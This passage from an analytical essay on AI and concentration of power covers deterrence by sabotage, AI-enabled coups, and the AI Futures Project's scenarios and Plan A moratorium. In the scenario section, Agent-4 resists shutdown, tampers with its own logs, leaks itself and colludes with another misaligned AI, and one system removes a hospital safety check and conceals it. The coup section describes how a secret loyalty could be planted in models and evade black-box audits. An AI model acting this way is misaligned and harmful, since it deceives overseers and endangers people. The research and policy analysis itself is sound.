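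The follower could make the threat more frightening by including targets outside the project. Abecassis thinks the follower would probably have to do this, and that it would turn MAIM from a threat to make the project fail into a threat of punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would go ahead at all costs if it expected this response. Some of these benefits are plausible, but they come from making a race slower and more expensive, which achieves much less than preventing one.

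### Getting restraint in return

The leader will stop only if it expects the follower to stop as well, because otherwise it would be handing over its lead. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But he expects that a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own development. Abecassis is more pessimistic, since neither country is content to stay where it is. China wants to match or overtake the United States in technology, and the United States wants to use AI to defend its values against China.

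Domestic politics could also prevent a deal that would benefit both countries. Wildeford and Delaney expect American critics to portray such a deal as giving in to Chinese blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would make a deal easier, because wary states will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. Any lasting version of MAIM therefore depends heavily on how well inspectors could detect it.

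The "mutual" in MAIM describes the relationship between the United States and China much better than either country's relationship with Russia. Russia has a weak AI industry, so others have little to sabotage and would gain little from its restraint in AI. But it has nuclear weapons, and it has as much to fear from American superintelligence as China does. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

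### How likely an attack is

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the steps in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These numbers are personal judgements, and the second leaves out the case in which the threat alone is enough and China never attacks.

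Burdette and Demelash look at preventive war over AI more broadly. Their 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that would make a preventive attack tempting. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they apply these variables to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

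This fits Copeland's theory, since a state about to lose its monopoly is dominant but expects to decline. It also knows from experience what AGI can do, whereas a follower has to rely on a prediction. The Americans who called for preventive war before 1949 also wanted to protect a monopoly, in their case a nuclear one, and in *AI 2027* the leading country considers bombing its rival's data centres. MAIM is mainly about attacks by the follower, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader may attack a follower that lets it succeed.

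Whether the follower attacks depends heavily on what its government believes. In the numerical example, the follower was certain that the leader would get superintelligence. If it thought the chance was only 50%, waiting could be worth as much as 37.5 points, more than the 35 from fighting. It has to be more than 60% sure before fighting is certain to be better. Fearon's argument in the Perry World House volume also implies a lower risk of attack, because a nuclear power that trusts its weapons to survive has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence and less to gain from attacking early.

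Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concludes from the RAND work that explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but that leaving them ignorant means they will have no plans when such AI arrives. If AI did become that powerful, governments would learn what was at stake anyway, but in the middle of a crisis, when they had the least time to check their fears.

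### What secrecy costs the leader

A leader that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might resist MAIM by protecting its data centres, committing itself to massive retaliation, and making it hard for China to tell how far American AI had advanced. They call this strategy risky, but it would keep a decisive American victory possible, and they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

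Secrecy protects the project best if nobody knows it exists, but a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay hidden. Partial secrecy may be worse than none, because a rival that can see the buildings but not the research has to guess how much time it has left. If it guesses too high, it may lose its independence, so it may attack early. The project may still be years from success, and the leader may have hidden the evidence that would have reassured the rival.

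Refusing an inspection also looks suspicious. A leader that is not trying to dominate can benefit from proving it, so a rival may take a refusal as a confession. The rival could easily be wrong, because even an honest company would want to keep out inspectors who might steal trade secrets or learn where an attack would do the most damage.

Delaney's recommendations for the two strategies conflict. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security. Someone who prefers the race should want protected data centres and training spread over many sites. But weak security would let in criminals and terrorists as well as Chinese intelligence.

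Two of the RAND critics have since helped to develop alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient, inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Missiles that could survive an attack made both superpowers safer, because neither had to fire first for fear of losing them. But unlike a missile in a silo, a well-protected AI project might keep getting more powerful. Protecting the follower's data centres would give it less reason to panic, but protecting only the leader's could convince the follower that it had to attack before the leader finished its work.

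The leader could also try to look less threatening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose, for instance, that it show it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that an adversary might attack because it believed AI could give the United States dominance, even if that belief were false.

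## From a lead to lasting power: coups and economic growth

A lead of a few months gives lasting power only if its owner uses it to gain something that rivals can't take back when they catch up. This could happen in two ways, neither of which requires an attack on another country. The leaders of an AI project, or a president with access to its systems, might use the lead to seize control of their own state. A state might use it to make its economy so much larger than those of all other states that they could no longer restrain it.

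### Why coups have needed many people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building to hold a vote, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers mostly held back, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

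Anyone who wants to seize a state needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. Even an established dictator relies on supporters who can desert him, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. Ordinary workers have some power too, because a general strike can make a country ungovernable.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They mean AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects most likely to attempt a coup with it. Such a coup could succeed with very few human accomplices, because AI systems could do the fighting and the office work and replace anyone who went on strike.

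### AI that openly obeys one leader

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that is loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the institution or the law. When a human army gets an unlawful order, thousands of people each have to decide whether to obey. In an automated army, a few people would settle this in advance by deciding whose orders the machines should put first.

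A head of state could ask that military machines put his orders first, on the grounds that war leaves no time for argument. The law might still forbid him to use the army against parliament, but the machines would be bound by that limit only if somebody had built it into them. Davidson and his co-authors expect armed forces to be cautious about full automation, but fear that competition with other countries will make them rush.

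A president might be able to start seizing power without robot soldiers. He could use AI systems in the tax office, the police and the intelligence services to find his opponents' weaknesses, watch their supporters and flood the country with propaganda. With AI doing this work, there would be no officials to leak the plan or refuse to carry it out. Elections might continue for years while becoming harder for the opposition to win.

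### AI with a secret loyalty

An AI system could also appear to serve its users or the public while covertly working for someone else. Members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* worry about this. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are best placed to create such a system, and describe how a chief executive might use it to take over a country.

The chief executive first replaces most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him, and no other human needs to know about it. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. The company sells each generation to businesses and government departments, and eventually to the armed forces. The models behave normally, so they pass the military's tests. Once enough of the country's weapons depend on them, they seize power for him.

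This plan would probably take years, and inspectors would have several opportunities to discover it. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding the loyalty in each of four generations. If those chances are independent, the loyalty goes undetected about 41% of the time. In practice, inspectors who miss the loyalty once will probably miss it again, so the chance of this could be much higher. It also rises if the inspectors rely on older AI than the company has.

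### AI that only a few people can use

A small group might also keep the best systems for itself. An executive or official could restrict access to a new model for security reasons or because computing power was scarce, and end up with the equivalent of millions of expert advisers that nobody else could consult.

The group might use AI systems to design weapons without employing any engineers who could report it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates how little space an automated force might need. Ten billion drones the size of large beetles, more than one for every person alive, would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Nobody can build such a force today, and making ten billion drones in secret would be much harder than storing them.

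The group could also hack the army's existing automated weapons. It might need only some of them, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. However, the rest usually stayed out because officers expected the coup to succeed and didn't want to fight their colleagues. Automated weapons wouldn't hold back for these reasons unless they were designed to, so the group might have to disable the forces it hadn't hacked.

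### Safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to check their systems for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want companies to enforce rules against misuse on everyone, including the chief executive, and to give several independent parties access to the most advanced systems. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy the AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

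Buying from several suppliers protects against a secret loyalty because a chief executive who had corrupted his own company's models would still face weapons that ran on other companies' models. Merging the leading companies, as in Aschenbrenner's Project, would remove this protection. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon also left itself with one fewer independent supplier. Anthropic says it wanted to rule out two uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. These are close to what a president would need for the first kind of coup. The Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, but that limit restrains a president only if someone else can judge what is lawful and make him stop.

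These safeguards are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead. A chief executive who might lose the race has good reason to support rules that would bind the winner, but much less reason once he has won.

### Would soldiers, courts and rivals stop it?

Armed forces take a long time to buy new equipment and even longer to trust it. If a takeoff lasts a year, most soldiers will probably still be human when it ends, so a plotter who relied on robots would have to wait. This delay makes a sudden military coup during a takeoff less likely, but it doesn't help much against a president who gradually gains control through the civil service. It also gives no protection once the army has automated, so safeguards would have to be ready by then.

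Courts can rule against a coup. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and he left. But courts rely on other people to carry out their rulings. Automation could make courts stronger or weaker, depending on how the government sets up its AI systems. AI officials that put the president's orders first would ignore a judge, but ones trained to follow court orders might obey judges more reliably than people do.

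Rival factions protect better against a coup if they have good AI of their own. Opposition parties, other companies and parts of the army could use it to look for signs of a plot and defend themselves. They would struggle to do this if one project had pulled far ahead, or if they had all bought their AI from the plotter.

Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A chief executive who gets rid of the people who might expose him also loses the people who could have told him that the AI had goals of its own. This risk might deter a careful person from attempting a coup, but a reckless one might go ahead and hand the country to the AI by mistake.

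### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that today's models lack the planning ability and situational awareness that a sophisticated secret loyalty would require, though they expect that models may soon have both. Simpler tampering is already possible. The paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes.

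Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether inspectors could find a loyalty planted in small open models, which favoured one politician in certain circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. The inspectors could question a model but couldn't look inside it. When they didn't know which politician it favoured, none of their five methods of questioning exposed the loyalty, even if they knew the circumstances that triggered it. When they knew the politician but not the circumstances, no method exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

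This matters for coups because inspectors would have a short list of suspects, perhaps a chief executive, a president and a few generals. The experiment suggests that the list alone would not help them much. They could test for loyalty to every suspect in every plausible situation. With ten suspects, a thousand situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, which a government could afford. But the inspectors might never think of the right situation, and ordinary models also sometimes give answers that look loyal.

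Checking the training data worked better. In one test, about 3% of the data contained the planted loyalty. An AI monitor read 100 random samples and gave three its highest rating for suspicion, one of which did contain the loyalty. That would be enough to start an investigation, although the numbers are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might be able to disguise the data. They expect examining the inside of a model to work better than questioning it, but they did not test any methods for doing so.

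The results are more encouraging about the threat from an outside attacker than about the threat from a company's own chief executive, who could decide who sees the training data and which AI checks it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend inspecting both the data and the finished model, securing the computers that produce them, and monitoring the AI in use in case those measures fail. They also want the US government to organise test attacks on AI companies. That could help against a disloyal executive or a foreign spy, but a president who planned to misuse the AI himself would be in charge of the people running the tests.

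### How one economy could outgrow the rest

A coup gives its leader control of only one country. That country might come to dominate the others without fighting them if its economy grows much faster than theirs.

Today a factory owner who buys more machines eventually needs more people to run them, which limits how fast industry can grow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe what could happen if AI and robots did nearly all this work. Factories could make robots, and the robots could build more factories, power stations and chip plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting acceleration an industrial explosion.

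In the simplest example, an automated factory can build another one in two years, and three quarters of the factories are used to build more factories. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. At first, the whole economy would grow more slowly, because most of it would not be automated. Later it might grow much faster. A robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock could earn back its price in under six months. Fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week, so self-copying machines might also become able to multiply faster.

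Now suppose that a country produces 25% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's. After t years the ratio is

(1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^t.

The country reaches half of world output when this ratio is 1, after about 4.7 years. It reaches 90% when the ratio is 9, after about 14 years. By then its economy is 41 times its original size and everyone else's has grown by half, so the country has become dominant while the others also got richer.

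The result is very sensitive to how fast the others grow.

| Yearly growth in the rest of the world | Years until the country has half of world output | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 20 |
| 15% | 9.0 | 27 |
| 25% | 28 | 84 |
| 30% | Never | Never |

The example keeps both growth rates constant, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. More output pays for more AI and robots, which produce still more output. If the growth rate is proportional to output, then output at time t is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant.

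Suppose two countries do not trade or share technology. One is twice as large as the other, so it starts out growing at 4% a year while the other starts at 2%. After 20 years it is six times as large as the other, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. In the formula, the larger country's output becomes infinite after 25 years, which can't happen, so growth must slow at some point. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

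### Trade and copying

Countries that trade freely with each other can grow like one large economy. If every country got the new technology at the same time, a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the others by cutting itself off, because they could trade among themselves and grow faster. In this model, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

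Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already about 25%, so it can't grow eightfold. But if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from one third of theirs to eight thirds, the United States would have about 73% of the world economy. Forethought gives a similar figure and notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half.

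No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have great trouble making advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example. A sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, so a country that already had more than half could threaten to stop trading to get better terms. It might also withdraw from trade gradually and lose less output.

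Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. Countries that are behind often grow quickly because they can adopt inventions that others have already developed, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Suppose the leader grows at 30% a year and the others at 3%, until they copy its technology after two years and also grow at 30%. The leader's share stops rising at about 35%. With a one-year delay, it stops at about 30%. To reach half, the leader would have to keep the technology to itself for almost five years, far longer than its lead in most of these scenarios. If its economy doubled every year, about 20 months would be enough.

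The leader's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by showing a German manufacturer how to build robots in its existing plants. The robots and any factories they built would then be in Germany. If the company refused to help, another American company might do so instead. The US government could ban such sales, but this would lower revenue and slow growth at home.

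Forethought therefore thinks a country would need a large, well-coordinated effort to outgrow the rest of the world, and is unsure whether any country would make such an effort. An alliance of democracies that wanted to stay ahead of authoritarian countries might make one by extending today's controls on chips. A small group that had seized the state and could overrule the companies might also make one, so a coup could make it more likely that the country would come to dominate others.

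Countries with the same technology could still grow at different speeds. In the factory example, a country that used three quarters of its factories to build new ones would grow by 32% a year, while one that used half would grow by 22%. The faster-growing country would double in size relative to the other every nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could gain power this way, since they may find it easier to hold down consumption and ignore environmental rules.

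### Resources and the reactions of others

Sunlight could supply plenty of energy for growth on this scale. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could provide a hundred times as much. But with today's designs, those panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, around three times what geologists think is available in known and undiscovered deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining and new materials to overcome this shortage. Until then, countries with large copper deposits could charge the leader very high prices or refuse to sell.

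If a country pulled ahead over 14 years, other governments would also see it happening in trade statistics, and its rivals could form a bloc, impose an embargo, steal the technology or threaten war. Peaceful growth gives them a weaker excuse to attack than a secret weapons project does, but the same reason to fear the future. Forethought deliberately leaves military reactions out of its analysis.

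If James Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, even a country with 90% of world output could not conquer Russia or China. A country's share of world GDP can also be a misleading measure of its power, because goods that machines make very cheaply may count for little in GDP, as farm products do in the United States today. Its production of robots, weapons and energy might be a better measure.

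A single company would find it harder still to outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, before a rival caught up. Forethought puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If the company's capital doubled only once a year, as estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. A later note says that an intelligence explosion makes the faster doubling more plausible, but the company would also have to keep its own government from intervening the whole time.

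### What could make control permanent

Most dictatorships eventually end because the people who enforce them change sides, the ruler dies, or a stronger country defeats them. AI might remove all three dangers. A ruler with AI soldiers and police could replace the people who helped him take power. Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

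Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor so that his regime in Spain would continue after his death. Franco died in 1975, and within three years the new king had helped turn the country into a democracy. AI systems could prevent a successor from doing this if they went on enforcing the dead ruler's wishes, checked their copies for changes and refused new instructions. But they would have to apply those wishes to situations he never imagined. If they followed his words too literally, the regime might fail in an odd way he would have hated. If they had more freedom to interpret his words, they might gradually change the regime themselves.

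A lead over foreign countries is harder to make permanent, because technology may eventually reach a limit. When the leader can no longer improve its technology, other countries can catch up, as they did with past dominant powers. The leader could avoid this by claiming new resources while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay far richer than the others even after they had the same technology.

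It isn't clear that the leader could take so much. Forethought asks whether a country with 60% of the world economy could get more than 90% of the solar system's resources, or whether the others would insist on their share. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it can't stop a country that can ignore everyone else. If each country took resources in proportion to its economy, the race for space would not increase the leader's share, but it would lock in the shares countries had when the race began, so a temporary lead at that moment could matter for a very long time.

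The regime could also break down from within. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that wins an AI race may not remain internally stable. Allies might quarrel over the spoils, or part of a space-based economy might grow powerful enough to break away. The ruler's AI soldiers might also be secretly loyal to the engineers who built them or to a foreign spy, or they might obey nobody at all. He would have as much trouble detecting this as the inspectors he had removed.

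## Several leaders or an agreed slowdown: two later scenarios

Lasting power of this kind requires a leader that nobody can check. The AI Futures Project has since written two scenarios without such a leader. In one, OpenBrain has close American rivals. In the other, the United States and China agree to slow down before anyone gains a decisive lead.

### Three American companies become one

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story on AI Futures Project's blog, the companies NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs begin 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. The story also has OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, resist shutdown. It assumes that AI is slightly easier to make safe than in *AI 2027* and that the US government reacts more competently, so competition can't explain every difference in the outcome.

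Competition makes the companies less careful, but it also alerts the public to the danger. All three sell their best systems early because they need money for chips. NeuroMorph's system removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it run faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The system's logs show that it had recognised the risk to patients and told nobody. Protests follow, and Congress passes a law that makes AI companies give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing. In *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, Congress does almost nothing.

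Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers copy it. In China it secretly allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. In October a leaked memo reveals the suspicions about Agent-4, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly suspects Agent-4. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the experts get no clear result. The President has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down anyway. He gives up less by doing this than he would in *AI 2027*, because he can use another strong American system instead.

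Elaris and NeuroMorph had already discussed a merger to catch up with OpenBrain, and the leak persuades them to go ahead. In November American intelligence finds that DeepCent has taken the lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee like the one in *AI 2027*. Competition has led the government to back the company with the more trustworthy AI instead of the one that was ahead, and the merged company uses 20% of its computing power for safety. These changes probably matter a great deal, but they don't spread power more widely.

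Agent-4 then publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offers to help several dozen governments. The United States responds by offering 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. It also gives its closest allies a vote on a few decisions, including any that might give it a decisive strategic advantage. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI continues to advance.

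The AIs settle the crisis among themselves. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner get three quarters of the resources in space, although in November they had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3 keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies. It accepts such poor terms because a war would kill people and because it fears losing everything more than the other two do. The weaker side gains by accepting more risk, as in Fearon's auction.

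On Earth, the story ends much like *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, with a world government led by the United States. In a commentary on the story, Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in his group's exercises. He also admits that Agent-4 gives up too easily in *AI 2027*.

In this scenario, AI progresses as fast as in *AI 2027*, but there are a different number of leaders. The speed of progress and the concentration of power can vary separately. A few companies could still dominate without superintelligence if progress levelled off, by acquiring the rivals, chips and customers. If progress stayed fast, several countries could still keep pace by sharing or stealing what the leader had.

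### Plan A

*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that AI development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when cheating benefits it. It can therefore show what a wise American government might achieve, but not how likely the country is to get one. China agrees because it shares some of the fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

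Under the deal, the two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They move almost all of them to licensed data centres, which each side's inspectors can visit. Private companies continue to build the AI.

| Period | What the companies may build | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2029 | Nothing more advanced, during a temporary halt | The American and Chinese governments |
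| Early 2030s | Better AI each year, up to a ceiling that rises equally for both countries | The same two governments, with other countries as near-voteless observers |
| Mid-2030s | AI as capable as the best human experts, confined to guarded data centres | The same |
| Around 2040 | Fully aligned AI, then superintelligence | AI over nuclear weapons and attempted coups, human governments over ordinary policy |

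(Alexander says the experts' AI would spend about ten years on safety research and everything else, but the story's dates leave it only about five.)

Other companies catch up because the plan requires every company to publish its algorithms and training code. This removes the private stock of ideas that Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive lead depended on. Companies would not publish the weights of their advanced models, because criminals could retrain a finished model far more cheaply than build one.

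Publication is also supposed to slow research, because a company would earn less from a discovery it had to share, but it may not have that effect. A participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had conceded this on a podcast. Researchers like to publish, so openness might attract more of them, and regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

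Countries outside the deal would get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth in exchange for following the rules. The plan would share the technology much more widely than control over it. It would also limit how far either superpower could outgrow the other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, so the two governments would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that everyone could monitor.

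### Finding a hidden data centre

Inspectors would start with sales records. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so their records show where most of the chips went. The largest data centres would also be hard to hide. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that might be running a secret military project.

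The inspectors would also have to know what the chips in a licensed data centre were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible system in which each data centre would have simple hardware used only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would run computations on sensitive data without revealing it. According to the study, countries could verify rules for data centres in this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years.

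The story about competing AIs shows how disruptive an agreement might be if governments sign it before this technology is ready. They have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, because inspectors can check both by looking. Intelligence agencies hope that less than 5% of the chips are still hidden. The economy is in disarray for months, and the AIs estimate that making enough chips that can enforce the treaty by themselves will take nearly a year.

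In the version of Plan A where a country cheats, its hidden project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the start of 2029, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s and uses about half of them for AI research, so the hidden project has about 0.5% as much computing power as the world uses for AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

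That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. At Aschenbrenner's rate of a threefold improvement a year, a hidden project that could use every new algorithm would make up a 200-fold shortage in less than five years, and could then match what all the world's research chips could do in 2029. If regulators halved the pace of improvement, the project would need almost ten years. For this reason, Plan A gets most of its progress from extra chips, which a government can count and switch off, rather than from new algorithms, which can't be withdrawn once they are known.

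A participant in the discussion doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace. He imagined a 200-person agency that is warned about a new training method from India and is still discussing it after companies in Europe and the United States have copied it. Others feared that someone would discover a method so efficient that superintelligence no longer needed a large data centre. But many improvements help only projects with large numbers of chips, and a hidden project might struggle to replace chips as they wore out. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

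### When a self-interested state would agree

A state might want a moratorium and still be tempted to break it. Suppose it values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at 20, and a moratorium that both sides keep at 60. If anyone races, there is a chance *p* that people lose control of the AI, which leaves everyone with nothing. A leader with a 70% chance of winning can expect

(1 − p) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) = 76 × (1 − p)

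points from a race. It prefers the moratorium if *p* is above about 21%. The follower can expect at most 44 points from the race, so it prefers the moratorium whatever the danger.

Now let *p* be 30%. The leader gets 60 points from the moratorium and about 53 from an open race. If it cheats and nobody notices, it is sure to win the race but still risks losing control, so it can expect 70 points. If the follower finds out, the open race resumes. The leader will keep its promise only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 60%. The follower has more to lose from a new race, so a 26% chance of discovery is enough to deter it from cheating.

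One reader of Plan A thought that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to break it. In this example, that is true only if governments think the danger is above 40%, because then even undetected cheating is worth less to them than the moratorium. Another reader replied that each government could always gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the deal allowed. This suggests that the real threshold is higher, because a small violation might bring some advantage with much less danger.

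A moratorium would also delay medical cures and economic growth. If the leader values the moratorium at only 50 points because of this delay, it will agree only if it puts the danger above 34%.

### Would China and the United States sign?

China may not see itself as the follower. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months but notes that China leads in other areas, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Its writer doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the plan's authors replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might want one if China caught up.

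The example partly supports him. If each country has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect at most 60 points from a race, so both prefer the moratorium if there is any danger. But if both overestimate their chances at 70%, each prefers the moratorium only if it thinks the danger is above 21%.

China and America might still fail to agree on terms. Some of the critics surveyed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) expect America to insist on staying ahead and China to reject any deal that allows it. Mowshowitz accepts that there may then be no terms both would sign, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them necessary.

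### Disagreements and stored-up danger

Plan A relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction". Each superpower puts data centres where the other could easily destroy them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If either country abandoned the deal, each could destroy the other's AI industry. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both countries make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

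According to the critical essay, the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In 2031, for instance, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents threaten and bargain until China agrees to a ban in both countries.

The essay's writer doubts that either government would give its main rival the power to wreck its economy on these terms. As with MAIM, countries would find it hard to know when to act, because they would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy everyone's data centres just to weaken the other. The plan's author conceded most of the objection, replying that he would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one,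 and that bargaining over research everyone can see would still be an improvement on the present.

Tom Davidson raised what Mowshowitz's survey calls the "dry tinder" problem. While the deal holds, the world keeps building chips it isn't allowed to use fully. If the deal then collapses, the race resumes with far more computing power than before, and an intelligence explosion could be much faster than the one the deal prevented. Plan A's limits on different kinds of AI use allow up to 100 billion H100 equivalents, 500 times as many as the world has at the start of 2029. Because companies publish their research, dozens might be able to join the new race.

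The plan's answer to Davidson is also mutually assured compute destruction. A government that broke the deal would lose the chips it needed to profit from breaking it. This works only if the other government recognises the violation in time and is willing to sacrifice its own AI industry, which the critical essay questions.

Some readers would prefer to destroy the chip factories and the machines that supply them. One estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would be less urgent. One Plan A author thought this might be as good as his own proposal or better. His main worry was that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could be a serious advantage in a world with almost no data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

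### Power for the enforcers

Inspecting nearly all the world's AI chips could let governments watch nearly everything people do with AI. According to the critical essay, the plan guarantees full privacy on computers equivalent to 100,000 H100s, but not on those equivalent to the other 100 billion. People would also be unable to run new advanced models on their own machines.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that this gives the state the tools for repression, and that the inspections would catch countries that break the deal but not governments that abuse it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, replies that the US government already has this power, because it can see into data centres and use the Defense Production Act to take over a company whenever it likes. The claim about takeovers overstates what the Act allows. A reader pointed out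 that the government now needs a good reason to make a company hand over its users' conversations, whereas the plan would give it direct access through the hardware.

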